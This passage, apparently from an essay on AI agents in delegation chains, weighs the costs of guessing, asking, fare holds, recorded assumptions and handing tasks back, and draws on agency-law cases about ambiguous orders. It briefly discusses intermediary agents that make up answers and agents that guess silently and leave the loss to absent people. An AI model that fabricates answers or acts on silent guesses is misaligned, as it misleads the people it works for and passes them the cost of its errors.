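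The thresholds are higher than in the earlier calculation for questions that pass through other agents, because a question cost $10 in total there and costs $10 per hop here. That is probably too much for hops between agents, since software can relay a message for very little and only the final hop interrupts a person. If the hops between agents were free but just as unreliable, asking would stay cheaper than guessing for up to eight hops. The formula also includes the cost of hops that a lost question never reaches. If the question always gets lost on the way up, correcting for this lowers the four-hop cost to about $65, which is still more than $60.

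Asking can become cheaper than guessing when mistakes are more expensive. If a wrong ticket cost $2,000, guessing would cost $600 on average and asking over four hops about $394. Raising the reliability of each hop from 0.8 to 0.95 would lower the four-hop cost in the original example from $75.42 to $51.13. Letting the payment agent message the employee directly would help more. With the same 80% chance of getting an answer, the agent's cost would fall from $59.28 to $22.

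Like the compounding formula for lost meaning, this one assumes that hops fail independently. It also assumes that the agent can tell when its question has been lost, which it can't if an intermediary makes up the answer.

When the employee can't be reached right away, asking also includes the cost of waiting for a reply. Suppose each hour of delay costs $4, mainly through rising fares. If the agent can message the employee directly, and the employee is certain to reply in eight hours, asking costs $10 + $32 = $42, which is still less than guessing. Guessing becomes cheaper once the wait exceeds 12.5 hours. If the same question has to pass through the assistant, an eight-hour wait raises the cost of asking from $41.60 to $73.60, so the booking agent should no longer wait for an answer. These figures apply if the agent pauses while it waits. If it keeps working on a guess, it avoids some of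 the delay, but the answer loses value as the work becomes harder to undo.

### Making the guess cheaper

An agent that can't get an answer may still be able to reduce the damage from a wrong guess. Some airlines let a customer hold a fare for a small fee before paying for the ticket. Suppose a hold costs $5 and reduces the cost of a wrong airport from $200 to $40, because the employee can still switch to another flight. Holding the fare from head office then costs

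5 + 0.3 × 40 = $17

on average, compared with $60 for buying the ticket. The agent knows no more about the traveller than before, and its guess is just as likely to be wrong.

The hold also makes a question less valuable. The agent can ask first and use the hold only if no answer comes, so $17 replaces $60 in the formula for several hops. Asking over one hop then costs $13.40, which is less than using the hold straight away, but asking over two hops costs $26.12, which is more. Without the hold, asking was worthwhile over up to three hops.

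However, the $17 depends on somebody checking the booking before the hold expires. If nobody does and the agent then buys the ticket, the hold has only added $5 to the cost of the guess. With a probability d that somebody catches a wrong airport in time, the average cost is

65 − 48d.

This equals $17 if somebody is certain to catch the error, $41 if there is a 50% chance that somebody will, and $65 if nobody looks. The hold is worthwhile if that chance is above about 10%. A developer who wants agents to work safely overnight should therefore consider when the person will return as well as which actions are reversible, because a two-hour hold will not help if the person is asleep for eight hours.

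In one AM-Bench run, GLM-5.3, running in Codex, received a brief about access permissions for a shared directory, but the brief didn't say what to set up. The agent listed its tools, read the existing policy, and asked which permissions the user wanted and what final action to take. It hadn't created a directory or changed any permissions, so the user would have had nothing to undo. But the brief allowed only a preliminary inspection, so the run doesn't show that agents hold back without being told to.

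### Choosing among the options

The booking agent needs the options below only if the staff records don't contain the employee's home city. The table compares them using illustrative costs again, including $4 for each hour of delay.

| Option | Average cost in the Sydney case | When it is cheapest | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | $60 | A mistake costs less than the effort of reading a note about it | The employee or employer, possibly without warning |
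| Wait for the employee | $10 plus $4 an hour | The employee will be back soon and no cheap reversible step exists | The employer, through higher fares and lost time |
| Ask an intermediary | $22 if it supplies the right fact 80% of the time and otherwise admits that it can't | The intermediary probably knows or can find out | The employee or employer, if the intermediary makes up an answer |
| Do only the reversible part | $17 if somebody checks in time, $65 if nobody does | Undoing the step stays cheap until the employee returns | Whoever pays for the hold, plus the employee, who has to check it |
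| Record the assumption and proceed | $8.70 if the employee catches nine errors in ten, $60 if none | The employee will read the note before free cancellation ends | The employee or employer, if the note comes too late |
| Hand the task back | $35 of the employee's time, plus the delay | A mistake would be large and permanent, and the agent can't send a question | The employee, who has to finish the work |

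Silent guessing has almost no advantages. Writing "I assumed you are leaving from Melbourne" takes an agent almost no effort, and in this example recording an assumption is never worse than guessing silently, if reading the note takes no time.

If the employee is away for now, the best choice depends on whether they return before free cancellation or a fare hold ends. If they return in two days but free cancellation ends after one, they will read any recorded assumption too late to cancel for free. Proceeding then costs $60, and waiting costs $202. If the airline offers a three-day hold and the employee has a 90% chance of noticing a wrong airport, the hold costs $21.80. If they return this evening, while cancellation is still free, buying the ticket and recording the assumption costs an average of $8.70.

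If the chain has no route for questions, the agent can still hand the task back, because every chain has some way to return a result. The booking agent can report that it needs a departure airport and has bought nothing. The assistant may then find the airport or ask the employee. This is more useful than a vague report of failure because the person or agent upstream can act on it at once. But if nobody reads the report for two days, handing the task back costs $35 + $192 = $227, far more than guessing. For a group booking in which a mistake would lose $3,000, guessing would cost $900 on average, so even that delay would be worth accepting.

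When only an intermediary can answer, the agent should consider how likely the intermediary is to know the fact. By the earlier calculation, asking the assistant a $10 question is cheaper than guessing if the chance of a correct and informed answer is above one sixth.

In every row of the table, people and organisations bear the loss, not the agent that makes the choice. A human travel agent who keeps buying the wrong tickets may lose customers, but a software agent has no similar incentive to avoid mistakes unless its developers build these losses into its training or instructions. The employee is also least able to object at the time because they are away.

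### How the law treated agents who could not easily ask

Courts faced a similar problem with human agents, people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), because they often had to act on unclear orders from a principal far away. Later courts cite the House of Lords' 1872 decision in *Ireland v Livingston* for the rule that an agent who reasonably and honestly adopts one meaning of an ambiguous order isn't liable if the principal meant something else.

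Under the American decision *Kinnear v. Powell*, a principal who gives an ambiguous order can't disown the agent's act by saying they meant something else. In another American decision, in the Federal Cases collection, the court similarly interprets an ambiguous order against the person who gave it. The loss from an unclear order thus tends to fall on the person who could have written it more clearly. If the order is clear, the agent must follow it strictly or refuse to act.

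An 1872 shipping case dealt with a ship's master who sold goods belonging to an absent owner. The master could do this only if the sale was necessary and he couldn't communicate with the owner. This rule concerned emergencies, not ambiguous orders, but it made the right to act alone depend on whether the owner could be reached, and the same question matters for an agent in a delegation chain.

By the 20th century, it was much easier to ask. In a case from 1926, a customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The English Court of Appeal decided that the bank should have asked about the mismatch. The House of Lords accepted that the bank had to take reasonable care over unclear instructions, but found that it had. Judges who agreed about the duty could still disagree about whether a particular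 gap was obvious enough to require a question.

The Court of Appeal made the link to communication explicit in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute over payment for a shipment of cloves. Judge Robert Goff wrote that if an ambiguity is plain on the face of a document, it may be right for the agent, "especially with the facilities of modern communications available to him", to seek clarification before acting, if there is time.

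In the UK Supreme Court judgment *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Leggatt (2023) treats Goff's remark as part of the older rule. An agent may rely on its own reading only if it has acted reasonably, which depends partly on how easily it could have asked. So the law kept the same standard, which became more demanding as asking became easier. Leggatt also limits the point to instructions that leave something unclear. The customer in that case had clearly told her bank to send £700,000 to accounts that turned out to belong to fraudsters, and the bank had no duty to question whether the payments were wise.

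By this standard, a software agent that can message its principal in a second has little excuse for guessing about an obvious gap. It has a better excuse if the principal is away and the decision can't wait. A delegation chain that gives the agent no way to ask questions is harder to judge. A ship's master at sea couldn't reach the owner, but a company that removes an agent's ask tool does so by choice, and it would seem odd if that gave the agent more freedom to guess. None of these cases deals with software, so this is an analogy and not a statement of current law.

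The cases also partly justify recorded assumptions. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a document could reasonably be read as authorising agents to make provisional contracts, which would bind their principals unless the principals objected. The court held that if the principals had failed to object within a reasonable time, a jury could treat their silence as agreement. A fare hold with a note about the airport is similar because it gives the employee time to object. But silence isn't evidence of agreement if the employee hasn't seen the note, and it would be another guess for a harness to treat an unanswered message as approval.

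A longer chain makes it harder to assign responsibility. If the assistant writes "from Melbourne", the booking agent sees no ambiguity in the order, so buying the ticket is reasonable by the standard for human agents. The assistant is harder to defend, because it could see that the employee hadn't named an airport, and it could have asked which one. Neither program can pay damages, so the employee or employer bears the cost of the wrong ticket unless a contract shifts it to the company that supplied or ran the assistant.
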